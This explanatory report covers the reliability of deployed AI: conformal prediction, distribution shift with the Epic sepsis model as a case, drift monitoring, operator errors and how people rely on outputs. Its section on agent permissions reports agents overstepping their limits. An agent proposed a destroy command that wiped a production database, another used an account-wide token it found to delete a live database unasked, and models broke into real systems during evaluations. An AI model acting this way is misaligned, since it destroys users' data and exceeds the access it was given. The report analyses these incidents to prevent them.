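Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, turns a model's output into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. The most common version has four steps:

1. Set aside *n* cases with known answers that the developers didn't use to train the model.
2. Give each case a score for how badly the model did. One choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
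3. Choose an acceptable error rate α and put the scores in order from lowest to highest. Take the score in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. For a new case, compute the score that each possible answer would have if it were right. Include every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 cases and an acceptable error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. For a patient with predicted probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure and 5% for asthma, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. For a numerical prediction, the score can be the size of the error. If the 90th smallest error is 3 days, a predicted stay of 8 days becomes a range of 5 to 11 days.

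The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time if the new case comes from the same source as the other 99. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are uncalibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets, which are less useful.

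The 90% is an average over the possible choices of cases to set aside. The true rate for a particular cutoff typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points with 99 cases set aside, and by about 1 point with 999.

It is also an average over patients, which can hide failures in a small group. If 2% of patients deteriorate, a system that always gives the set "stable" is right 98% of the time but misses every patient who deteriorates. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate cutoff for these patients, but they then need enough of them among the cases set aside.

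A set with one answer doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right either. Suppose a yes-or-no system produces a set for each of 100 patients, and 50 of the sets contain both answers. Those 50 can't be wrong, so if 10 sets are wrong, all 10 are among the 50 with a single answer. A hospital that acted on the single answers and sent the other patients to a doctor would be wrong on 20% of the answers it acted on. It would have to test that error rate directly to guarantee it.

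The guarantee depends on the new case and the cases set aside being exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Patients drawn at random from one population are exchangeable, but patients from a new hospital may not be exchangeable with them. The assumption can also fail within one hospital. If the cases set aside are 99 readings from only five patients, they provide little information about a sixth, because readings from the same person resemble each other. An agent's steps aren't exchangeable either, because each step depends on the ones before. The cutoff comes from recorded answers, so the guarantee covers the recorded answer, which may be wrong.

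## Changed conditions and use outside the tested range

A model's test results reflect the patients, equipment and medical practice of the hospitals where it was tested. If another hospital starts using the model, or conditions change at a hospital where it was tested, the model's error rate can rise even though every reading is accurate and nobody has altered the model. Researchers call this difference between test conditions and conditions of use "distribution shift".

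### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let *x* stand for a patient's readings and *y* for the true outcome. P(*x*) is how common each set of readings is, P(*y*) is how common each outcome is, and P(*y*|*x*) is the chance of an outcome for a patient with given readings. *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift* (2023) lists three types of shift, which differ in what changes:

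- In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes and P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. For example, a hospital starts admitting older patients, but an 80-year-old with given readings faces the same risk as before. The model may do worse because it learned from few patients of that age.
- In label shift, or prior probability shift, P(*y*) changes, but the readings typical of each outcome stay the same. For example, pneumonia becomes more common in winter but looks no different.
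- In concept drift, P(*y*|*x*) changes. For example, a new drug makes a once dangerous set of readings much safer.

Label shift also changes P(*y*|*x*) indirectly. In the earlier example of rare events, 27% of alarms were true when 2% of patients deteriorated, and 82% were true when 20% did. A model that still outputs the old risk is badly calibrated, though it may rank patients as well as before. Developers who know the new rate can correct the probabilities without retraining the model.

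Real shifts often combine more than one kind of change. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) notes that covariate and concept shift almost always occur together in images, because noise both changes the picture and makes it less clear what the picture shows.

### Dividing a rise in error between its causes

Suppose a model gets 2% of easy cases and 20% of hard cases wrong. Hard cases then become more common. Later, the relationship between readings and outcomes changes, which raises the error rate on hard cases to 30%.

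| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In testing | 90% of cases, 2% wrong | 10% of cases, 20% wrong | 3.8% |
| After the mix changes | 60% of cases, 2% wrong | 40% of cases, 20% wrong | 9.2% |
| After the relationship also changes | 60% of cases, 2% wrong | 40% of cases, 30% wrong | 13.2% |

In the second row, the model performs exactly as tested on each type of case, but its overall error rate has more than doubled.

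The total rise is 9.4 percentage points. Changing the mix first, as in the table, attributes 5.4 points to the mix and 4.0 to the relationship. If an analyst changes the relationship first, the error rate rises from 3.8% to 4.8%, and the new mix then raises it to 13.2%. This order attributes 1.0 point to the relationship and 8.4 to the mix. The results differ by 3 points because the new relationship adds 10 points to the error rate on hard cases, and the new mix raises the share of hard cases by 30 percentage points. This part of the rise occurs only when both change. Averaging the two orders, which is the idea behind Shapley shares, gives 6.9 points for the mix and 2.5 for the relationship.

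Published methods handle this ambiguity by convention. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard formula:

change in error = (E₁[*Z*₀] − E₀[*Z*₀]) + E₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀]

E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new cases. For given readings, *Z*₀ is the expected error under the old relationship and *Z*₁ is the expected error under the new one. The formula changes the mix first, so it gives 5.4 and 4.0 in the example. The paper's own method also searches for subgroups with large losses, which an average can hide. Before the analysis starts, experts choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth reporting.

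Some kinds of case may also occur in only one of the two settings, which leaves nothing to compare. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore measures the change in the relationship on a shared mix of cases. In one of its examples, a model trained to predict employment using data on people in West Virginia lost accuracy in Maryland. The method suits developers who have enough labelled data from the new state to test a model but not enough to train one. The result still depends on the choice of shared mix. If that mix were 80% easy and 20% hard in the example above, the change in the relationship would account for 2.0 points and the change in the mix for 7.4.

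*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) further splits the change in the inputs into a change in baseline variables and a change in the other inputs among cases with the same baseline values. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which concerns credit scoring, first tests whether a change in the composition of borrowers explains the loss of performance, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to the model. This fixed sequence is easy to apply, but the remainder could also include the effects of corrupted data or wrong labels.

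All these splits need true outcomes from the new setting. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) points out that without them, estimating a model's accuracy on new data requires an assumption about the shift. An estimate that assumes label shift may be wrong if the real change is covariate shift.

### The Epic sepsis model

These distinctions are hard to apply to a real failure such as that of Epic's sepsis model, which missed about two-thirds of cases at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

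*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's health system, which had supplied none of the training data. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model computed a score every 15 minutes during each stay, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

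With an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of all stays). That works out to 843 true alarms and 6,128 false ones, so only 12% of the alarms were correct. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group most likely to benefit from an alert.

According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic responded that a higher threshold would be appropriate for doctors and nurses. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss even more cases. It would not change the area under the curve of 0.63, because that measure covers all thresholds.

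### Alerts during COVID-19

The pandemic then abruptly changed the patient population. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

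Part of this rise occurred because hospitals cancelled planned operations and the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the 953 daily alerts from before the pandemic would have covered 14% of those who remained. But alerts also rose to 1,363 a day, so the model was flagging more patients in total.

The researchers did not measure whether these alerts were correct. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, so an alert could correctly identify a patient in danger even though hospitals had designed their response for bacterial infections. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites research which found that the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. A large change in the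 number of alerts is therefore weak evidence that accuracy changed, but this one made the system unworkable for Michigan's nurses.

### Poor records, a poor model or different patients

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of the original regression formula, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The table gives results for version 2, with each threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

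| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same encounters and did worse than version 2 at every site. This counts against Santoro's explanation that late and incomplete records caused the original failure, because Michigan's records were good enough for much better predictions. Local tuning may have helped version 2 work around gaps in the records, but it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas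 and colleagues, 2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.86 for an untuned version 2 at three hospitals around Boston.

Missing data still affect Version 2, which can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. The 2026 study therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis before having a blood count, which removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital that relied on the model would have no usable warning for those patients.

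The evidence against the model's design is stronger. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise and when. It also used antibiotic orders as an input.

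Kamran and colleagues tested how much Epic's sepsis model depended on doctors' suspicions. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and changed only which of the model's scores they counted. The area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a relevant test or treatment. Early prediction is also harder because less information is available, so the researchers built a simple comparison model that didn't use doctors' orders. Its area under the curve fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a smaller drop than that of Epic's model.

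Differences between patients explain some of the variation between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. Version 1 of the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The four-site results for version 2 fit this pattern. Michigan and Oregon treat more complex patients, whose sepsis more often begins after admission, and the model did worse there even after local tuning.

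The same effect appears inside one health system. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained version 2 of the model at Mass General Brigham. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the area under the curve was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that, in another hospital, 95.1% of the clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department but only 37.7% in intensive care, which may explain the gap. Statistical significance also depends on the number of patients, so these percentages may exaggerate the difference.

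The scoring method can affect a model's measured performance as much as the patients it is tested on. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters and obtained figures of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. Tuttle and colleagues' figure of 0.86 used only the highest score from each stay. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the figure fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-stay method makes the model look better, partly because patients without sepsis usually go home sooner and have less time to trigger a false alarm.

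The model's design and Epic's choice of labels are therefore the best-supported explanations for the 2021 result, and Michigan's complex patients probably made the result worse. COVID-19 played no part, because the study ended before the pandemic. To isolate the effect of the patients, researchers would have to run version 1 both at Michigan and at the hospitals that supplied its training data, with the same definition of sepsis and the same scoring method. Version 1 remains in use, and Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still had it.

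### Scope monitors and uncertainty wrappers

A scope monitor is software that checks, while a system is in use, whether each case falls within the model's application scope. For a traffic-sign recogniser, it might use GPS to check whether the car is in the country where developers tested the model. For a hospital model, it might check the patient's age and type of ward. If a case falls outside the scope, the system can withhold its answer or ask a person to decide.

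The uncertainty wrapper combines such a monitor with a decision tree that groups cases by input quality. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, sensors or small models measure conditions such as rain or a dirty lens, and developers measure each group's error rate on cases they didn't use to build the tree.

The wrapper outputs a cautious upper limit on the error rate instead of the observed rate. If a group has 50 test cases and no errors, the upper limit at 99% confidence is 8.8%. With 200 cases and no errors, it falls to 2.3%. Jöckel and colleagues used 99% confidence for their blood-cell models. They removed groups with fewer than 200 cases for one model and fewer than 50 for the others.

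The wrapper then combines this limit, *u*, with the probability *p* that the case is outside the scope. As in the first section, the chance of a correct answer is at least (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*), and the combined uncertainty is 1 minus that product. A sharp image from a place that is probably outside the scope might have a *u* of 2% and a *p* of 60%, which gives 60.8%. A rainy image from a familiar road might have a *u* of 10% and a *p* of 0, which gives 10%. The operator can also use the separate estimates to decide whether to clean the lens or stop using the model there.

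A tiny change can move a case into another group in a decision tree, so a pedestrian 14.9 metres away may get a very different estimate from one at 15.1 metres. The 2022 study used simulated street scenes to test five ways of smoothing these jumps. Random forests, which average many trees, gave the most promising results, but they were harder to interpret and took longer to run.

More fundamentally, the monitor checks only the factors its developers thought of. A GPS check can detect that a car has left Germany, but not that Germany has introduced a new road sign. In early 2020, a check on age and ward would have accepted most COVID-19 patients, even though the disease was new.

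### Drift alarms and late outcomes

Hospitals can also monitor groups of patients for gradual or sudden changes, most directly by tracking the model's accuracy. Dutta and colleagues did this weekly for less than six months and found no decline. Slow changes take longer to detect. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* trained a sepsis model on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. If the decline was steady over nine years, false alarms rose by less than one per 100 patients each year.

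Tracking accuracy requires true outcomes, which may arrive late. Suppose a hospital makes 50 predictions a day and learns each outcome after 14 days. If the error rate rises from 9.2% to 13.2%, the hospital might need about 300 outcomes to distinguish the change from chance. Collecting them would take six days after the initial 14-day wait, and by then 1,000 patients would have received predictions from the less accurate model.

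*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that avoids the delay because it doesn't need patient outcomes. The monitored model predicted death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor compared the model's outputs for recent patients with those for earlier ones. It detected differences between types of hospital and changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. With the changes in testing, the model's area under the curve for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

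At two hospitals, the monitor did not flag a switch to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. It also found no shift when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but it did find one in April 2020 when they used a 14-day moving window. A long window can average away a short disruption. Updating the model after an alarm improved its performance during the pandemic, but updating requires recent outcomes, so the same delay applies.

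Alarms that don't use outcomes can't reliably detect concept drift. In the earlier example, such an alarm could detect that hard cases had risen from 10% to 40%, but it would miss the later rise in their error rate from 20% to 30%, because the readings and the model's outputs would look the same as before. It can also sound when nothing is wrong, since a change in the patients doesn't always reduce accuracy.

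Outcome records can be misleading even when they arrive on time. The 2026 four-site study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so it left out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. Wong and colleagues also warn that alerts may prompt doctors to order these tests and drugs, which would make the model seem more accurate. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites, which suggests the effect was small there. But if a model and the doctors both miss a patient's sepsis, accuracy tracking based on these records will count the case as a correct prediction.

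## Operator mistakes in setting up and instructing the system

A system with an accurate model and sound data can still fail if an operator chooses the wrong setting or leaves something out of an instruction. The model may then correctly answer a question the operator did not mean to ask.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason divided unsafe acts into four types, and safety specialists in many industries use his classification:

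- In a slip, the person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly. For example, a nurse means to mute the alarm for bed 6 and mutes the one for bed 9.
- In a lapse, the person forgets a step. For example, a hospital's software team turns off alerts during an update and forgets to turn them back on.
- In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan is wrong. They may apply a familiar rule where it doesn't fit, such as using an adult alarm threshold on a children's ward. They may also misunderstand the system. For example, a patient doesn't tell a chatbot about his medicines because he thinks it can see his medical record.
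- In a violation, the person knowingly breaks a rule. For example, a programmer whose company requires staff to review an agent's commands turns on automatic approval to meet a deadline.

*Understanding human failure*, a British safety leaflet, describes violations as "deliberately doing the wrong thing". HPOG's *Managing Human Failures*, a guide for the oil and gas industry, defines them more neutrally as deliberate deviations from a rule or procedure. The second definition fits the programmer better, since he may believe that automatic approval is safe.

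Each type needs a different remedy. Training can correct a misunderstanding, but it does less to prevent slips and lapses, which even experienced people make in routine tasks. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from Ireland's workplace safety authority, the HSA, recommends better design for these, such as controls that work the same way everywhere.

*Prescribing errors by junior doctors* applied Reason's classification to hospital prescriptions and found that some errors belonged to more than one type. The researchers also added a category for communication errors. A similar category would be useful for language models, since people operate them mainly by describing what they want.

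### Settings, calibration and data entry

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a staff member planned a patient's radiotherapy at home on a laptop with a small screen. They apparently clicked on the wrong function in the planning software and moved the target area. The plan passed a review by someone else that should have caught the error, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. The report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mentions no harm to the patient.

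The click was a slip. A range check would probably have missed it, because the new target was also a possible treatment site. The reviewer would have had a better chance of noticing the change if the software had listed every change since the previous version.

Other reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning describe wrong settings. One user replaced the manufacturer's settings on an ultrasound scanner with their own, and the images failed to show a leaking heart valve. This delayed treatment, and the patient died, although the effect of the delay is unknown. In another case, staff defined a calibration curve incorrectly, and seven radiotherapy patients received higher doses than intended. Manufacturers wrote most such reports, and researchers can't independently verify them.

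A wrong setting can affect every patient, while a typing error usually affects only one. Suppose a hospital enters 1,000 patients' weights. If each entry has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the hospital should expect about one wrong weight. If there is instead a 0.1% chance that someone has set the software to read kilograms as pounds, the expected number of wrong weights is still one, but in that case all 1,000 would be wrong together.

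Errors that affect every patient's record are easier to detect. If a ward's average recorded weight jumps from 75 to 165, staff will probably notice that someone has switched the units. If one patient's weight of 150 pounds (68 kg) is recorded as 150 kg, the error is much harder to spot, because some patients do weigh that much. Having two people enter each value separately catches most typing errors, since they rarely make the same one, but it doesn't help if both copy the same wrong number from a note.

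### Incomplete instructions

A form can require a patient's age before the user continues, but a chatbot accepts almost any message. People without specialist knowledge may not know which facts to include. In a pilot study reported in *LexPilot* (2026), 16 students read about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. The eight law students were better at including the crucial facts than the eight without legal training. The sample was small, and the students had no personal stake in the case.

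Models don't always detect that information is missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a test that removed the second half of a user's final message. Some models still gave confident answers, including a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression. Automated scoring can hide this problem. When four language models judged 50 answers, each approved between 10 and 16 that a panel of three people considered inappropriate.

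### The Oxford study of medical advice

The best evidence on how the public uses chatbots for medical decisions comes from a randomised study led by the University of Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues released *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten medical scenarios each. Participants had to name the relevant conditions and choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

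The researchers randomly assigned people to four arms. People in three arms used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in the control arm used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's. Each arm produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

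| Model | Model alone, given the full scenario | Model in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The control arm did better than all three, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time. The people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control arm.

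On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points from the model alone to the conversation, and by at least another 34 points from the conversation to the participant's answer. Missing information can therefore explain at most about two-fifths of the total loss, and probably less, because the models also misinterpreted some messages. In one scenario, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

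The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and in 9 of those 16 the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Those 9 conversations are 30% of the sample, which is close to the 26-point fall, but 30 conversations are too few for a precise estimate.

The rest of the loss occurred after the model had named a relevant condition. Some participants may have misread or distrusted the answer, but the models also made it hard to use by suggesting an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

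The participants weren't ill, which may have affected what they chose to mention, and the models date from 2024. Newer models still tend to give advice too early. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models in July 2026 with four scripted patients who began with vague complaints. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. One patient, who was vomiting and suspected food poisoning, was a diabetic who had skipped insulin. None of the models' first replies included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines.

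The patient's omission counts as an operator mistake because it leads to a result the patient didn't expect. The term doesn't imply that the patient should have known better, since in medicine it is the doctor's job to ask. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which doctors who had only read the referral letter and questioned the patient reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

### Wrong instructions and excessive permissions

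A mistaken instruction to an agent can cause damage before anyone reads the output, whereas a mistaken question to a chatbot produces a bad answer. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports two examples. At a large US retailer, an employee gave an email bot faulty instructions, and within six hours it had wrongly told over 18,000 customers about refunds or cancelled orders. At an electronics company, an error in a prompt put an 85% discount on a leading product for three hours, and more than 700 customers placed orders. Both examples come from an executive at a company that sells employee-monitoring software, and the evidence is weak because she didn't name the retailer or the electronics company.

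A better documented case happened on 26 February 2026. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code to set up a new website. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and keeps a list of them in a "state file". Grigorev's lapse was forgetting to copy this file when he changed computers. Without it, Terraform treated his existing servers as missing and began to create duplicates.

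Grigorev stopped the process and told the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of servers. He didn't notice when the agent replaced the current file with the old one, which listed the live servers of his online course platform. It then proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command to finish the job. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. The command deleted the platform, 2.5 years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service found a copy that he couldn't see and restored the data after 24 hours.

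Grigorev blamed himself, but several faults contributed. Claude had recommended keeping the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, and he had rejected this advice to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. With separate infrastructure, the same lapse and command would probably have destroyed only the new website. The agent also made an error when it switched state files.

Permissions determine how much damage a wrong command can do. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS deleted the company's live database. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent was running in the Cursor coding tool with Claude Opus 4.6 and should have affected only a test environment. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the account from the hosting company Railway, reports that the agent found an access token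 (a code that works like a password) on a user's computer and sent the deletion command without being told to delete the database.

The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the company's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. The excessive permission was a dormant fault, harmless until the agent made a bad decision and found the token. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Railway's design more than the agent's decision, because a single command could delete the data and backups without confirmation. Railway later recovered the data.

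Companies have an interest in how people describe such cases. Amazon, for example, attributed a December 2025 outage to "user error" after engineers had let its Kiro agent make changes, as Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. AI developers also make configuration errors. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security evaluations.

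### How specialists measure use errors

In a usability test, researchers watch people carry out realistic tasks and record each error and its apparent cause. The participants should resemble the real users and work in similar conditions. A test of radiotherapy software on large hospital monitors, for example, might not reveal a problem that occurs on a small laptop.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real people. The simulated results also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

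Usability tests are good at finding common errors but often miss rare ones. A test with 15 participants has a 79% chance of revealing an error that each person has a 10% chance of making, but only a 14% chance if each person's chance of making it is 1%. Even if none of the 15 makes a particular error, the true rate could be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence).

Specialists compare systems by dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities to make them. The result depends on what counts as an opportunity. If staff set up a device 60 times, enter 20 values each time and make 3 errors in different setups, the error rate is 5% per setup or 0.25% per value.

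When errors are too rare to count, engineers estimate their probability with human reliability analysis. One method, HEART, starts with a typical error probability for the kind of task and raises it for each condition that makes errors more likely:

error probability = base probability × [(*m*₁ − 1) × *a*₁ + 1] × [(*m*₂ − 1) × *a*₂ + 1] × …

Here *m* is the most that a condition can multiply the error probability, and *a* is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how far the condition applies. Suppose an operator follows a procedure to change a system's settings, a task with a base error probability of 0.003. Time pressure has an *m* of 11 and inexperience an *m* of 3. If the analyst chooses an *a* of 0.4 for time pressure and 0.5 for inexperience, the error probability is 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 3%. With an *a* of 0.8 for time pressure instead, it is 5.4%.

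The estimate therefore depends heavily on judgement. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) criticises analyses that give precise and usually very low probabilities of human failure without recording their assumptions or data sources. The methods also came from work in power stations and other industrial plants, where tasks differ greatly from writing a prompt or choosing an agent's permissions.

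A reviewer who relies heavily on the operator's work will miss more errors than an independent one. If an operator makes an error 3% of the time and an independent reviewer misses 10% of errors, the chance that an error gets through is 0.3%. For a reviewer who relies heavily on the operator, an older method called THERP replaces the 10% with (1 + 0.1) ÷ 2, or 55%, which raises the chance to 1.65%. The radiotherapy review may have failed because of such reliance, though the report doesn't explain why the reviewer missed the change.

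### Interface constraints and confirmation steps

An interface can prevent some omissions by asking for the missing information. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked follow-up questions. The versions that asked questions were on average 27.57% more accurate. Fixed lists of questions worked about as well as letting the model choose what to ask.

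Google was testing its own system, and the researchers could check accuracy only for people who reported a clinician's diagnosis. The study also measured whether the right diagnosis was among the model's five suggestions, so it doesn't show whether users understood the answer. In the Oxford study, more than half of the loss came at the stage when users had to understand the answer.

A written instruction to the model can also help, but less reliably. When Hua and colleagues told their models to ask the most urgent questions before giving advice, premature home-care advice fell from 9 of 12 conversations to none. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply.

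Narrow permissions limit an agent more reliably than instructions do, because they work even when the model misinterprets its task. An agent whose token only covers a test project can't use it to delete a live database in another project. Grigorev now lets the agent propose changes but runs every command himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform can't delete and tests each day that he can restore them.

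Confirmation steps are good at catching slips, because the person sees an action they didn't intend, but worse at catching mistakes. Grigorev had read the agent's proposal to run the "destroy" command and considered it sensible, so he would probably have confirmed it. A message that listed the live database among the items to delete would have been more useful than one that only asked whether to continue.

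People also learn to approve requests for confirmation without reading them when the requests are frequent. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 2,000 is dangerous, so the user sees a dangerous one about every ten days. If the agent asked only before irreversible actions, perhaps twice a day, one request in 20 would be dangerous and the user would have more reason to read each one. Claude Code lets users choose which actions need approval, but Nolan notes that some programmers give the agent more freedom to save time.

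An undo function works for slips, lapses and mistakes if someone notices the error in time. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway's website allowed users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway (2026) has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. An undo function can't recall 18,000 sent emails, so such actions need a limit or a check beforehand, such as sending the first ten messages to a member of staff.

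## Operator mistakes in acting on the output

People who receive an output may accept it when it is wrong, which is over-reliance, or reject it when it is right, which is under-reliance. A staff member who reads the first ten emails in a batch, for example, can stop a faulty batch only by noticing something wrong in them. People may also misunderstand a correct output, or correct a wrong one without everyone learning of the correction.

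### Measures of reliance

The override rate, the share of outputs that staff reject, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor measure of whether they reject the wrong outputs. The table shows why, using three imaginary nurses who each receive 100 yes-or-no outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Override rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
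| Nurse A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20% | 100% |
| Nurse B | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 20% | 68% |
| Nurse C | 0 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 20% | 60% |

Nurse A catches every error, nurse B's rejections are no better than random, and nurse C rejects only correct advice. Accepting all the advice would give 80% correct decisions, so nurses B and C make the results worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) accordingly uses a definition of appropriate reliance that depends on distinguishing correct from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

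Researchers usually measure this by recording a person's answer before and after the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures, neither of which depends on whether the advice was right. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer, as a fraction of the original gap. If a doctor expects a patient to stay for 10 days, the model predicts 6 and the doctor settles on 8, the weight is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

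*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures that do:

- Relative AI reliance = cases in which a person who was wrong switched to correct advice ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which a person who was right resisted wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

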